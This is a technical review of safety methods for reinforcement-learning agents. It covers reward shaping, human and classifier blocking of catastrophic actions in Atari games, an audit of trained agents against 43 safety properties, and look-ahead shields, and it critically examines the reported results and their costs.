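With $\gamma = 0.99$, the proof's limit on $\eta$ is about 0.005, and the best scale on Atari, $\eta = 2$, was roughly 400 times that. Within the limit, the agent's values for each state converge to the original ones divided by $1+\eta$, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. At $\eta = 2$, the gap between two sets of value estimates could in principle grow almost fivefold per update. Adamczyk and colleagues also saw faster learning beyond the limit in a small grid world, where about three times the permitted scale cut the number of updates by some 20%, but they leave the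 reason open.

They also found that the method worked much better when the potential came from the constantly changing main network than from the slower target network, which is hard to reconcile with the usual advice on stability. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that methods of this kind contain a feedback loop, because the agent's estimates shape the rewards it uses to learn new estimates. An agent that wrongly rates a dangerous state highly would receive a shaping bonus for approaching it, at least until its estimate improved.

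Adamczyk and colleagues measured only scores, so their experiment gives no direct evidence about constraints. It also does not show that the method carries over to robots. In simulations with continuous motor commands, they saw a clear improvement in swinging up a pendulum and no significant improvement for a humanoid. A one-legged hopper improved slightly, but that may be due to chance.

Other recent work tries to avoid hand-written potentials. *APF+* (2025) has the agent learn a potential from its experience in games with complex screens. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potential from a model trained on images and text, for tasks with a clear goal and few rewards. This potential may keep improving during training because earlier research extended the guarantee of Ng and colleagues to potentials that change over time, though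 the potential at final states must still be zero. The guarantee can be extended only so far. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one well-known method for turning arbitrary advice into a potential was later found to be able to change the best policy.

*RECREG* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to safety rules that a simple automaton can check as the agent acts. It compares two ways of deriving a potential from the automaton. One made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal result. The other, called cycle-based shaping, made learning more stable and reached the optimum. With a second learning method, cycle-based shaping improved both safety and task performance. These results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but does not determine how quickly an agent finds it or how many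 rules it breaks on the way.

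## Blocking dangerous actions compared with penalising them

The strictest aim is to have no violations, even during training. Penalties cannot achieve this because an agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from the penalty. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) pursued this aim by having a person block each dangerous action before it reached the game. They count an action as catastrophic if this person considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly but may never hit a pedestrian.

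### How the blocking works

At every step, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. It lets harmless actions through to the game. It replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The system stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked the action.

Nobody can watch an agent for tens of millions of frames, so the human overseer works only at the start. After 4.5 hours, Saunders and colleagues paused the game and trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on the overseer's stored decisions. The Blocker is a convolutional network that takes the screen and the proposed action and predicts whether the overseer would have blocked that action. It replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and in their scheme it stays in place permanently.

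The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a threshold. It is meant to stop every catastrophic action, and blocking a harmless one only slows the agent's learning. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

Blocking also makes the size of the penalty much less important. Suppose an agent in Space Invaders proposes to move left and fire at something it must not hit. The Blocker removes the shot and sends only "left", which leads to a state $s'$. With a penalty of 1, the two actions have these values:

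$$Q(s,\text{left and fire}) = -1 + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,\text{left}) = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Both lead to the same next state, and the reward $r$ is never negative in this game. The forbidden action is therefore worth at least 1 point less, however many points the shot might have earned. Without blocking, the penalty would have to outweigh those points, as in the driving example.

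### Three stipulated catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues declared one outcome in each game catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | Learning agent | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | A3C | "Up" |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN, clipped rewards | The same action without firing |
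| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | A3C | A new choice by the agent |

Double DQN is a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation by using one network to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value. A3C instead adjusts the probability of each action directly and has no replay buffer. The main experiments on Pong and Road Runner used A3C, so they do not test DQN.

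An agent can avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment. For example, a paddle that is about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Saunders and colleagues excluded catastrophes that can't be avoided this late, such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent those, an overseer would need to play the game well and foresee the danger. When a catastrophe can be avoided at the last moment, the overseer only has to recognise the danger and know one way to avoid it, and the classifier has an equally simple pattern to learn.

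*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this choice matters. In its simulation, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version, the puck can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the other, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so braking from top speed takes about 13 steps. A blocking scheme modelled on that of Saunders and colleagues prevented catastrophes in the first version but failed in the second, where an action can look harmless until it is too late to brake. Cars and heavy robot arms also take time to stop. Xu and colleagues largely solved the problem by using a learned model to predict several steps ahead before allowing an action.

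### Results with blocking

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues had thought replacing actions might make a game harder to learn, because the same button would no longer always have the same effect. They saw no sign of this, and agents with blocking improved faster than agents that were only penalised.

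The Space Invaders agent made only random moves for its first 25,000 steps, so zero violations is a real achievement. However, the rule was easy to obey. Players can gain an advantage by shooting a slit through a barrier and firing from behind it, but the DQN did not appear to use this strategy, and blocking it did not harm performance. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how blocking affects the score when the rule forbids a strategy the agent relies on.

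In Pong, Saunders and colleagues also attached the Blocker they had trained on A3C's play to other agents, including a Double DQN and an A3C agent they had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. The agent rewarded for entering the zone was the hardest test, because an agent that has learned to stay away rarely attempts anything the Blocker needs to stop.

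In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The agent still found dangerous situations that the classifier did not recognise.

Mistakes in the labels also mattered. An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the rate to 0.0001. Two of the researchers had overseen the agent themselves, with the game slowed down. Overseers who know the rule less well, or who must react at full speed, would presumably make more mistakes.

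### Why the penalised agents kept causing catastrophes

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalised but not blocked once the human overseer had left. They made the penalty larger than the highest total score an agent had reached, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so that no agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, clipping cut the penalty to −1, so they could not rule out that agents gained by breaking the rule.

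The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In a short conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) plot the running totals. In Pong, the total stays below 100 over 16 million frames. In Space Invaders, the graph covers only 7 million frames, and its scale runs to 180,000. The clipped penalty may account for much of this difference. The clipping also makes Space Invaders a poor test of whether a large penalty would work, and it is the only game in which they compared blocking and penalties for a DQN.

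Pong is more informative because the penalty there was large enough. The remaining catastrophes may be due to chance, since A3C picks its actions at random according to their probabilities and will occasionally pick a very unlikely one. Another possibility is that the agent forgets. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe in the long run, with and without random choice and with learning on and off. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

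| How the agent chose its actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to their probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Most of the attempts came from continued learning. With learning on, removing the random choice raised the rate from about 0.012 to 0.079 attempts per episode, when it should have stopped the attempts if chance were the main cause. With learning off, the rate was about 0.003 with random choice, which chance probably explains, and zero without it. The stronger evidence for the effect of learning is the difference between 0.079 and 0, the two rates without random choice, since 0.012 and 0.003 are only about two standard errors apart.

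Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting. Intrinsic fear was meant to break the same cycle in DQNs. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

A3C updates its network every 20 steps from its latest experience and cannot replay old accidents, so it has even less protection than a DQN. The table covers only A3C, and the evidence about DQN comes from the toy tasks of Lipton and colleagues.

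The blocked agent also forgets the danger, as its attempts show, but the Blocker intercepts them, so the agent can relearn the danger without causing harm. The Blocker does not forget because its training is over. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders expects that the agent will eventually stop proposing blocked actions and should then be safe to deploy. The Pong figures support this only for an agent that has stopped learning and always takes its most probable action. Even then, freezing the agent while its probability of a catastrophic action is high will preserve that tendency.

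Raising the penalty further would not prevent forgetting, and it can stop an agent from learning at all. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in an arena with open edges. Their standard agent, a descendant of DQN, earned 1 point per apple and lost 1 for falling off. When they tried penalties of 5 and 10, its training no longer converged.

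### The cost in human time

Blocking replaces the agent's accidents with a person's working hours. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to go through for each catastrophic one. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough:

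$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The cost was this low because a beginner blunders often. After 200,000 frames, the agent had mostly learned to stay away from the zone, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. Had the overseer started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

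without a break, or more than 330 working days of eight hours. By this formula, a more careful agent makes it more expensive to train a Blocker. That is awkward for anyone who wants to add a Blocker to a robot that already works fairly well.

Human oversight also takes longer when the danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large building and dies by walking off ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that watching them would take a person at least a year. They don't show the calculation. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break. At 0.8 seconds for every fourth frame, it would take nearly eight months without a break, or almost 700 working days. The estimate is rough, but either figure is more time than anyone would spend on one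 game.

In Space Invaders, once the overseer had blocked a few shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers this way would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This is easy in an emulator, but someone would have to move a physical robot close to each hazard.

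Handing over to the classifier saved about 97% of the human work or more. In the 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames the agent needed would have taken 125 hours. At the stated rate it would have taken 500 hours, so they seem to have assumed that the person judges only every fourth frame.

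Agents that learn faster have since made it more practical for a person to check every action. In 2023, BBF needed about two hours of play, or roughly 108,000 decisions. At 0.8 seconds each, a person could check them all in 24 hours without a classifier. However, the games on which BBF reached human level do not include Montezuma's Revenge, and a person checking nearly identical screens for three eight-hour days would miss some dangerous actions.

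### Attempts to reduce the labour

The formula suggests making the classifier learn from fewer examples. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, using two small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. A person blocked actions for at most 1,000 steps. Meanwhile, a planner with a learned model of the environment chose the moves. The researchers expected these moves to give the classifier a better range of examples than an ordinary learner's moves would.

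After 1,000 labelled steps in the water world, the classifier agreed with the person in 89% of test cases, compared with 78% when the examples came from an ordinary learner. The gain came from fewer false alarms. Prakash and colleagues also claim that their classifier caught a higher share of dangerous actions on average, but in their own figures the average over the four amounts of training data tested was 98%, against 98.5% for the ordinary one. During training, their complete system had 7 catastrophes against 54 in one world and 22 against 157 in the other. Some of this improvement came from the planner rather than blocking, since the planner reduced catastrophes even without a classifier, from 162 to 49 and from 188 to 100.

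Xu and colleagues reduced $\rho$ instead. They started some episodes close to the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent kept heading for it. Their overseers needed only about 0.1 seconds per label because they only had to judge whether the agent had touched an obstacle. The work still took three to five hours per task, or 108,000 to 180,000 labels at that speed. Letting the agent keep heading for obstacles makes sense in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean relying on the overseer's reflexes more often.

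Rahtz and colleagues removed the need for quick reactions. Twenty contractors first steered the agent around the arena for 160 hours in total while trying to avoid danger, and a network learned from these recordings to predict what the agent would see next. People then spent 10 hours rating short clips that the network had generated, including clips of dangerous behaviour. They could take their time because a slow rating causes no accident. The resulting agent caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than the standard agent with its penalty, and most of the remaining events were the contractors' own mistakes. The human work took 170 hours in total, far more than 4.5, though the task was also harder.

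In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says he would ideally want a system that asks for feedback only when it detects an unfamiliar situation. He also points out that a complete handover to the classifier may be impossible if the agent meets some dangers only late in training. But the 2017 paper acknowledges that the component that decides when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The Road Runner Blocker failed to meet an equally strict requirement.

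By 2026, human intervention was commonly used to train real robot arms, but mostly for purposes other than blocking dangerous actions. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained system that takes over when a robot arm stops making progress and steers it back towards a state from which earlier attempts succeeded. On five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the share of steps in which a person intervened fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 100 test episodes per method, that increase could be due to chance.

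These figures count the steps in which a person takes control, not the time spent watching. An overseer preventing rare accidents must pay attention throughout, even if there is hardly anything to correct. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck", because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely such training can run.

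People's corrections are also less reliable than the Atari experiments might suggest. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This does not undermine the Pong result, because judging whether a paddle is about to enter a forbidden zone is much easier than guiding an arm. But it suggests treating an intervention as a sign that something was wrong, without assuming that the substitute action was right. An earlier method called RLIF, described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), does this by giving a negative reward when an intervention starts. *UniIntervene++* itself uses a learned system for both the timing and the correction, but keeps human takeover as a safety backup.

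## Trained agents tested against 43 safety properties

Penalties and blocking both require someone to choose a rule before training starts. Most published Atari agents had no such rule and learned from the score alone. In 2021, Giacobbe and Kroening tested whether such agents obey sensible rules anyway. They wrote a library of safety properties for Atari games, checked trained agents against it, and then added a program that looks a few steps ahead and overrides unsafe moves. They conjectured that satisfying the properties helps an agent score well. If so, an agent that has learned to score well might also have learned to satisfy them.

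### Turning a rule into a label

In this work, a safety property $\varphi$ is a function that gives every state of a game one of two labels:

$$L_\varphi : S \to \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$$

An agent satisfies the property if it never enters a state labelled "unsafe". The researchers defined these states using the actions so far, the screen images, the life counter and the rewards, all of which an observer can record. The console's 128 bytes of memory determine what happens next, but nobody documented what each byte means, and the researchers found even simple properties hard to define from them.

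The simplest labels use the life counter. A state is labeled unsafe if the counter is lower than in the previous state. This check takes a line of code and works in any game with lives.

Other labels come from the score. In Boxing, the agent loses a point each time the opponent lands a hit, and the opponent wins by a knockout after landing 100 hits. The agent cannot lose points in any other way, so a program can add up the negative rewards and mark the state as unsafe when the total reaches −100.

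Some rule violations can't be identified from the lives or the score. In Assault, the player's gun overheats if it fires too much, and the punishment is the same as for being shot. Lives alone can't be used to distinguish the two, although avoiding overheating is a separate and much easier skill. For rules like this, the researchers wrote pixel detectors, some of which track the position of an object. These labels took the most work and are the most likely to contain mistakes. If a detector misses an overheated gun, an unsafe run looks safe.

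The properties vary greatly in difficulty, and two groups of easier ones have names. A property is **shallow** if an agent should be able to satisfy it by looking no more than 10 frames ahead, or a sixth of a second. Not overheating the gun in Assault is shallow, because the player only has to stop firing in time. Giacobbe and Kroening list three others: staying in bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk, a fuel rule in Gravitar, and not surfacing too early in Seaquest.

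An agent has to satisfy a **minimal** property to reach even 10% of a human's score. In Bowling, the rule is not to miss all the pins, since a player who never hits one scores nothing. Minimal properties are easy to satisfy but not necessarily shallow. A bowling ball takes a long time to reach the pins, so a program would have to look hundreds of frames ahead to detect that a throw will miss.

The longer version of the paper has 43 properties for 30 games and seven trained agents, while the abstract of the conference version has 42 properties for 31 games and six agents. The abstract also defines minimal properties differently, as those that an agent making random moves satisfies more than half the time. Neither difference affects the main findings.

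### What the check proves

The check exploits the fact that Atari games are deterministic. The researchers used no-op starts with 30 different waiting times, which gave 30 starting states:

$$I = \{s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{29}\}, \qquad s_{i+1} = P(s_i, \text{no-op})$$

Here $P$ is the emulator, which returns the next state. A trained agent that always takes its highest-rated action is deterministic too, so each starting state leads to one sequence of play. The program follows that sequence to the end of the episode and labels every state. The agent satisfies the property if every state in all 30 sequences is safe, and fails otherwise.

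The researchers call their method exact because these 30 sequences cover every case. It also needs no knowledge of the game's internal mechanics, which the emulator hides, as Giacobbe and Kroening point out. Earlier methods for verifying neural networks either examined the network alone or needed a mathematical description of its environment.

The proof covers only the conditions tested. Each episode lasted at most five minutes, or 18,000 frames, so an agent that overheats its gun in the sixth minute could pass. The emulator also fills its memory with random values at startup, using a seed from the system clock, and a different seed could produce different starting states. The list of waiting times is also slightly uncertain, because the authors' poster gives a range from 0 to 30 frames, which would make 31 starting states instead of 30.

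The proof does not extend to sticky actions, which is a much larger gap. Random frame skips also make a complete check impractical, although the number of possibilities is finite. If every action lasts three, four or five frames, ten decisions can unfold in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways, and twenty decisions, which take little more than a second of play, can unfold in about 3.5 billion.

Passing the check shows only that an agent obeys the rule in one very predictable version of the game. A violation is more general evidence, because the run containing it is a concrete counterexample. The same run could occur under sticky actions if the emulator happened not to repeat any actions, though this would be extremely unlikely if the run is long.

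### How the trained agents did

To choose the agents, the researchers ranked 29 algorithms by how often each placed in the top five on a game. They kept the leading algorithms that had published trained agents with benchmark results, which were Rainbow, A3C, Ape-X and IQN. Ape-X collects experience from many copies of a game at once and replays the most informative parts. IQN builds on DQN and estimates the whole range of returns an action might bring, not just the average. The researchers added the original DQN for comparison. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents in all.

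Testing each of the seven agents against all 43 properties gave 301 analyses, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of them (24%). All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, and only four properties were satisfied by all seven. Results for the other 15 varied by agent.

| Properties | Analyses | Analyses in which the agent satisfied the property |
|---|---|---|
| 24 that every agent violated | 168 | 0 |
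| 4 that every agent satisfied | 28 | 28 |
| 15 on which the agents differed | 105 | 44 |
| All 43 | 301 | 72 |

Nearly two fifths of the successes came from four rules on which the agents did not differ. Three of the four were minimal, so an agent could hardly have scored without obeying them. In training, the agents had learned the rules that their score depended on.

Training had not reliably taught the agents the easy rules. Three of the shallow properties were violated by at least some agents, and every agent violated one of them. Giacobbe and Kroening were surprised that some agents avoided dying, which people find hard, while agents broke rules such as staying in bounds, which takes no planning. In individual runs, they also often saw an agent handle a complicated, risky situation correctly and then fail in a simple one. They suggest that the reward or insufficient training is to blame,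 which seems right but incomplete. A DQN learns to avoid an event only to the extent that the event lowers its score, so it matters little how easy a person finds the rule.

Agents with higher rewards also tended to have more safe runs. The correlation was 0.69, so differences in reward account for roughly half the variation in safety (0.69² ≈ 0.48). But if each of the seven agents contributes one data point, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in twelve. It's still plausible that better players break fewer rules, since many of the rules forbid losing a life. The more useful finding is that no algorithm reached 50% safe runs, including the ones that played best.

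The researchers conclude that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, and that the remaining violations are relatively rare. Their own figures contradict this. The agents failed in 229 of 301 analyses, and for more than half the properties, every agent failed. In most analyses, either every run was safe or none was, and the failures were mostly not cases of a single bad run out of 30.

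The remark could be true if safety is measured in frames rather than runs. A run counts as unsafe if it contains a single unsafe state, so an agent that overheats its gun once in 18,000 frames fails just as one that overheats it a hundred times does. Most agents may well be safe in most frames, but the reported results count runs and don't show how many violations a typical run contained.

The researchers read the all-or-nothing pattern as a sign that their properties are robust and insensitive to random variation. But the 30 runs of each game may all have passed or all failed because they were nearly identical. Waiting a few frames at the start varies a game very little, and Machado and colleagues had found that it makes no difference in Freeway. More varied conditions, such as sticky actions, could have produced many more mixed results.

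### The results for DQN

IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and then Ape-X, which puts the DQN agents in the lower half. IQN's lead is hard to credit to its estimates of the whole range of returns, because in its standard form it still chooses the action with the highest average return and doesn't use those estimates to avoid actions that occasionally end in disaster. Rainbow generally outscores A3C on Atari but had fewer safe runs here, which is another reason not to infer safety from a score.

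The two DQN agents differed noticeably, although both used the same algorithm. One came from the Atari Zoo, a collection of trained agents published by researchers at Uber, and the other from ChainerRL, a software library. The researchers concluded that safety depends on incidental and poorly understood details of how someone implements and trains an agent. This is a problem for certifying an algorithm, because each check covers only one set of network weights and every new training run produces another set to check. The checks take little computation, since all 301 analyses together use at most 163 million frames, fewer than one ordinary DQN training run.

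The DQN that the researchers later fitted with a look-ahead program had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties. Even if every run on the other 17 had been safe, its overall share of safe runs could not have exceeded 40%. IQN had no safe runs on 21 properties, which limits its maximum share to 51%.

DQN dates from 2013 to 2015 and the other agents from 2016 to 2018. There appears to be no published audit of later agents, such as Agent57 or BBF, against the same properties. Higher-scoring agents would probably do better on rules about staying alive, but there is less reason to expect improvement on rules that barely affect the score.

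### Shields

An agent that breaks a rule can be retrained or given a shield, a component outside the learned policy that replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe. The Blocker of Saunders and colleagues works this way, but it learned from a person's decisions and could be wrong. Alshiekh and co-authors, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, wanted a guarantee that the agent would obey its safety rules.

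*Approximate Model-based Shielding* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) outlines how such a shield is built. The designer writes the rule as a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks events and enters a failure state when an event breaks the rule. The automaton and a description of the environment together define a two-player game, in which the shield chooses actions and the environment chooses the worst outcome each action allows. Solving the game means finding all the states from which the shield can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does.

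The solver works backwards from failure. For example, a car driving towards a wall can change its speed at each step by at most 1 metre per step, and it then moves at the new speed. If the car is 0 metres from the wall and its speed is 2, it can only slow to 1, so it will crash. The solver marks this state as lost. If the car is 2 metres away and its speed is 3, it can slow to 2 at best, which takes it to the lost state. The solver therefore marks the earlier state as lost too, although the crash is still two steps away. It continues until it finds no more lost states, and the shield then forbids every action that could lead to one.

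A shield of this kind allows all other actions, so it interferes with the agent as little as possible. It also works with any learning algorithm, because its only inputs are the state and the proposed action. Giacobbe and Kroening add that safety rules are usually easier to satisfy than the task the agent is learning.

The guarantee requires someone to know the relevant rules of the environment in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli list this as a limitation, along with the computing needed to solve the game. Both limitations apply to Atari. The rules are hard to extract from the emulator, and 128 bytes of memory can take $2^{1024}$ different values, or about $10^{308}$, so no solver could go through them all. A designer would first have to simplify the game heavily, and the guarantee would then hold only if the simplification left out nothing important.

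### Looking a few steps ahead

The bounded-prescience shield tries moves in the emulator first, so it does not need a description of the game. It simulates only a fixed number of steps, the look-ahead horizon $H$, which was 5 in the main experiments.

At each decision, the shield saves the current state and simulates what the agent would do over the next $H$ steps. If all the states are safe, it rewinds the emulator and plays the agent's first action. If one is unsafe, it goes back and tries other actions until it finds a sequence of $H$ steps with no unsafe state. If several first actions can begin such a sequence, the shield plays the one the agent rates highest, which for a DQN is the one with the highest Q-value. If every sequence leads to an unsafe state, the shield plays the agent's original choice.

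In Freeway, for instance, a chicken may be waiting below a lane of traffic. When the lane is empty, moving up and moving down are both safe, and the shield does nothing. When a car is about to pass, moving up would lead to a collision within the horizon, so the shield blocks that move and the agent chooses between waiting and moving down.

The two versions of the work describe the test for an allowed action differently. In the abstract, the shield chooses an action only if all the sequences that follow it are safe. In the longer version, one safe sequence is enough. The poster matches the longer version, since its shield intervenes only when the agent's action makes an unsafe state unavoidable. Under the stricter test, a car could not drive towards a wall if some later choice within the horizon might cause a crash, even if the driver could easily brake.

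In the longer version, the guarantee for a policy $\pi$ takes this form in every state $s$:

$$\big(\text{some safe path of length } H \text{ from } s \text{ begins with } \pi(s)\big) \;\lor\; \big(\text{no path of length } H \text{ from } s \text{ is safe}\big)$$

The researchers call this bounded safety, and the shield guarantees it by construction. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because once no safe path remains, the second half of the condition holds whatever the agent does. A car that is certain to crash therefore still satisfies bounded safety. The shield is guaranteed not to overlook a way out within $H$ steps, but there may not be one.

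The car shows how a short horizon fails. Suppose it is 5 metres from the wall at a speed of 3, and the agent tries to keep that speed. With a horizon of two steps, the shield finds that the car can move 3 metres, slow down and move another 2 without hitting the wall, so it allows the action. At the next decision the car is 2 metres from the wall at speed 3, and every path ends in a crash. With a horizon of three steps, the shield would have detected the crash and slowed the car to 2 straight away, which leaves enough room to stop. The puck that Xu and colleagues used needed about 13 steps to brake from top speed, so a horizon of 5 would often have been too short for it.

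Randomness would weaken the guarantee further. In a deterministic game, the agent can always follow the safe path the shield has found. Under sticky actions, the emulator might repeat the previous action instead, so a path that was safe in the simulation might have been safe only by luck. A shield for such games would have to look for actions that are safe however the emulator responds, or at least likely to be safe, and simulate more futures for every move.

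### Why the search is usually cheap

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the horizon. A game that uses all 18 joystick actions has

$$18^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$$

paths of five steps. Trying all of them from scratch takes about 2 million simulated steps, because many paths share their first moves. If each step were a single frame, an emulator running at 6,000 frames a second would need five and a half minutes to choose one move. With a horizon of 10, the number of paths rises to about 3.6 trillion.

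The shield rarely has to do this because it checks the agent's own path first. When that path is safe, as it usually is, the check takes five simulated steps. When it is not, a safe alternative is often close by, and the search can stop as soon as it finds one. The shield also keeps a record of unsafe paths from one decision to the next, so it doesn't have to explore them again.

The shield needs the most computation when every path leads to an unsafe state but only at the last step, because it has to simulate all of them to establish that no path is safe. If every first action led straight to an unsafe state, 18 simulations would be enough.

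Some rules, such as hitting a pin in Bowling, require looking ahead hundreds of frames, which no realistic amount of computing would allow. This limit doesn't matter for the Bowling rule, which all the agents satisfied anyway, but it does matter for dangers that build up slowly in other games, such as the falling oxygen supply in Seaquest.

### The effect on DQN

With a horizon of 5, the shield made both DQN and IQN satisfy all the shallow properties in all 30 runs, without further training. Giacobbe and Kroening report the same for every agent they shielded. A DQN that had learned to overheat its gun stopped doing so once a program checked its next few moves.

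For most of the other properties, the shield made no visible difference. The 26 properties on which DQN had no safe runs still had none afterwards, so its share of safe runs remained below 40% at best. The conference version reports 24 of the 42 properties that no agent satisfied before shielding, and the abstract's chart shows that no agent satisfied 22 of these afterwards either. The number of properties that all six agents satisfied rose from four to nine. Four of the five additions were the shallow properties, and the fifth was a more difficult one.

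The all-or-nothing count may hide some progress, because a run would still count as unsafe if the shield reduced an agent's violations from fifty to one. Measuring violations per minute would have shown whether the shield helped with the 26 properties or had no effect, a difference that would matter a great deal on a robot.

Shielding raised the agents' average score only marginally. The researchers think this explains why training had not removed the violations, since the agents had so little to gain by avoiding them. Agents that score higher also have more safe runs, but making a given agent safer barely improves its score, so the correlation between reward and safety probably arises because general skill raises both. Training an agent for longer is therefore an unreliable way to make it obey a rule that hardly affects the score.

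The shield did not noticeably lower the agents' scores, which is good news for using shields with rules like these. But it also means that the experiment did not test a rule that an agent could break to score higher, where the shield would have to override the agent repeatedly. The experiments with intrinsic fear and human blocking did not test such a rule either.

A shield of this kind also does not change what the agent has learned. The DQN still gives overheating the same Q-value, so it would immediately return to its old behaviour if the shield were removed. This is harmless as long as the emulator is available to predict outcomes. A robot would need another source of predictions.

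### How much depends on the choice of rules

The choice of properties is subjective, and it affects the headline figures most. Adding 20 more rules as easy as hitting a pin in Bowling would have sharply raised the share of successful analyses without any change in the agents. The finding that agents violate most safety properties therefore applies only to this list, and the 24% figure does not measure how safe Atari agents are in general.

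The list also contains many demanding rules. The poster shows 16 properties outside the shallow and minimal groups, and eight of them forbid dying, in games such as Beam Rider and Demon Attack. Losing one life in five minutes breaks such a rule, although players get several lives in these games because they are expected to lose some. A good human player would presumably fail many of these tests too. Without human results for comparison, it is hard to tell whether an agent plays badly or the game is difficult.

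Some of the rules overlap, so one weakness in an agent can produce several failures in the totals. An agent that overheats its gun in Assault loses a life, so it violates both the rule against overheating and the rule against dying. Running out of oxygen in Seaquest also violates two rules.

These objections do not apply to all the findings. Whether a particular DQN overheats its gun in Assault does not depend on which other properties are on the list, and the rule against it is not unreasonably hard. Comparisons of one agent with and without a shield also remain valid, because both versions face the same rules. The shallow properties, though few, are the most informative part of the library because they show capable agents breaking rules that a look-ahead of a fraction of a second is enough to satisfy.

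The subjectivity of the rules is also less of a problem because Giacobbe and Kroening released their labels and their checker, so anyone who finds a rule silly can drop it and run the analysis again. Goodall and Belardinelli used the labels in their own work on Atari in 2023, combining several of them into the Seaquest rule about divers, collisions and oxygen. Their agents had to obey the rules while still learning, and their shield looked ahead in a learned model instead of the emulator. By 2024 they were applying the method to Safety Gym, and there is little sign that other groups have adopted the Atari properties as a standard test.

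## Looking ahead in a learned model during training

Giacobbe and Kroening's shield needs the emulator, which a robot does not have, and they used it only on agents that had finished training. Goodall and Belardinelli addressed both problems in two papers in 2023. Their agent learns a model of the game while it plays, and a shield uses this model to look ahead during training. The shield needs a detector that labels each state as safe or unsafe, but no description of the game's rules. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* tests the idea on two games. The second paper extends the theory and compares five agents on five games.

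### How the shield decides

The world model is a neural network that compresses recent screens and actions into a compact internal state. From that state and a proposed action, it predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. The first paper used the DreamerV2 system and the second used its successor, DreamerV3. In both, the task policy, which plays for points, learns entirely from play simulated in the model, 15 steps at a time. Violations in simulated play harm nobody, so the researchers count only those in the real game.

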